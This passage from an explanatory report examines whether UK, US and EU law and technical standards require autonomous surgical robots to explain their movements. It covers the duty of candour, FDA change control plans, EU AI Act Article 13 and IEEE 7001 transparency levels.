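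The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) describes the response as setting ten priorities for the next year without immediately changing the law, and Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports a commitment to legislate later.

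An injured patient in England already has some right to an account. The statutory duty of candour requires a hospital to tell her about a serious safety incident, give a true account of all the facts it knows, and apologise. If a robot clipped her common bile duct, the hospital would have to say so. But if nobody knows why the robot clipped that duct, the hospital can comply by telling her that.

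British doctors have to warn patients of material risks and discuss reasonable alternatives before an operation, as the Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A patient would very likely be entitled to know that a surgeon could do the operation instead of a robot, and that the robot had never operated on anatomy like hers.

### Permission to change a trained policy

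Regulators traditionally approve a device in a fixed form and review significant changes to it. This is awkward for software that manufacturers want to retrain often, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

The FDA's guidance, reissued in August 2025, divides such a plan into three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, including the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. A plan can cover updates to every robot or adaptations to a single hospital, in which case two robots of the same model could have different policies.

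A plan for the grasper that gripped too close to the duct could allow retraining on additional demonstrations of the same task, provided that the new policy made fewer close grips and dropped the gallbladder in no more than 10% of tests on inflamed tissue. The corrected policy would meet the first condition but fail the second, because it dropped the gallbladder in 27% of such tests. The manufacturer would have to improve the policy or submit a new application. It would not need to establish in either the plan or the application why the old policy tended to grip near the duct, though knowing the reason would probably make the problem easier to fix.

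The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but for systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The manufacturer would also have to follow device law's separate rules on changes. In the UK, the National Commission recommends change control plans (Recommendation 6), and Mills & Reeve report that the MHRA has promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes.

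### Technical standards

Engineers have gone further than legislators in defining what an explanation might be. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, came from a working group chaired by Alan Winfield, who had also proposed the "ethical black box". It sets separate transparency scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and experts in legal proceedings.

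| Level | What the user can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Written information on how the system works, with example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

SRT-H's sub-task instructions would only partly meet level 3, because they contain no reasons. Level 4 would be more useful for an audit. A surgeon could ask what the robot would do if the tissue were shining and nobody had exposed the duct, and developers could find the answer by running the policy on suitable images, without needing it to describe itself. At both levels, an assessor would have to check separately that the explanations were faithful.

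The standard can be used to specify and measure transparency, but others have to decide what level a surgical robot should reach. A hospital could require level 4 in a contract. That requirement would bind the manufacturer more firmly than any of the FDA's principles.

The standards specific to surgical robots barely cover explanation. IEC 80601-2-77 sets basic safety requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment, and IEC TR 60601-4-1 gives guidance on medical equipment with some autonomy. Both help manufacturers prevent dangerous movements and keep the operator in control, but neither requires them to find out why a network requested a movement. Europe also needs standards that turn the AI Act's general wording into technical requirements, and Taylor Wessing noted in its account of the May 2026 agreement that these were not yet ready.

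### Whether the law requires reasons

Article 13 of the AI Act is the provision most likely to require explainability. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for hospitals "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". On a narrow reading, a surgeon can interpret a movement policy's output if a preview shows her that the clip applier is about to close around the left-hand tube. On a broad reading, she would also need to know why it is going there.

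Recital 72, in the Act's introduction, gives the broad reading some support because it refers to the opacity of AI systems and states that hospitals and other users should be able to understand how a system works. But recitals do not impose duties by themselves, and the article requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. Those two words would be hard to account for if every high-risk system had to be able to explain its outputs. Article 86 also supports the narrower reading, because there the legislators expressly created a right to an explanation but gave it to people affected by other kinds of system.

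The narrow reading is therefore the more natural one, though no court has had to decide between the two readings. Article 13 will not apply to surgical robots before August 2028, and may never apply to them. As of late 2026, none of these laws, guidelines or standards requires anyone to explain why a surgical robot's learned policy made a particular movement.
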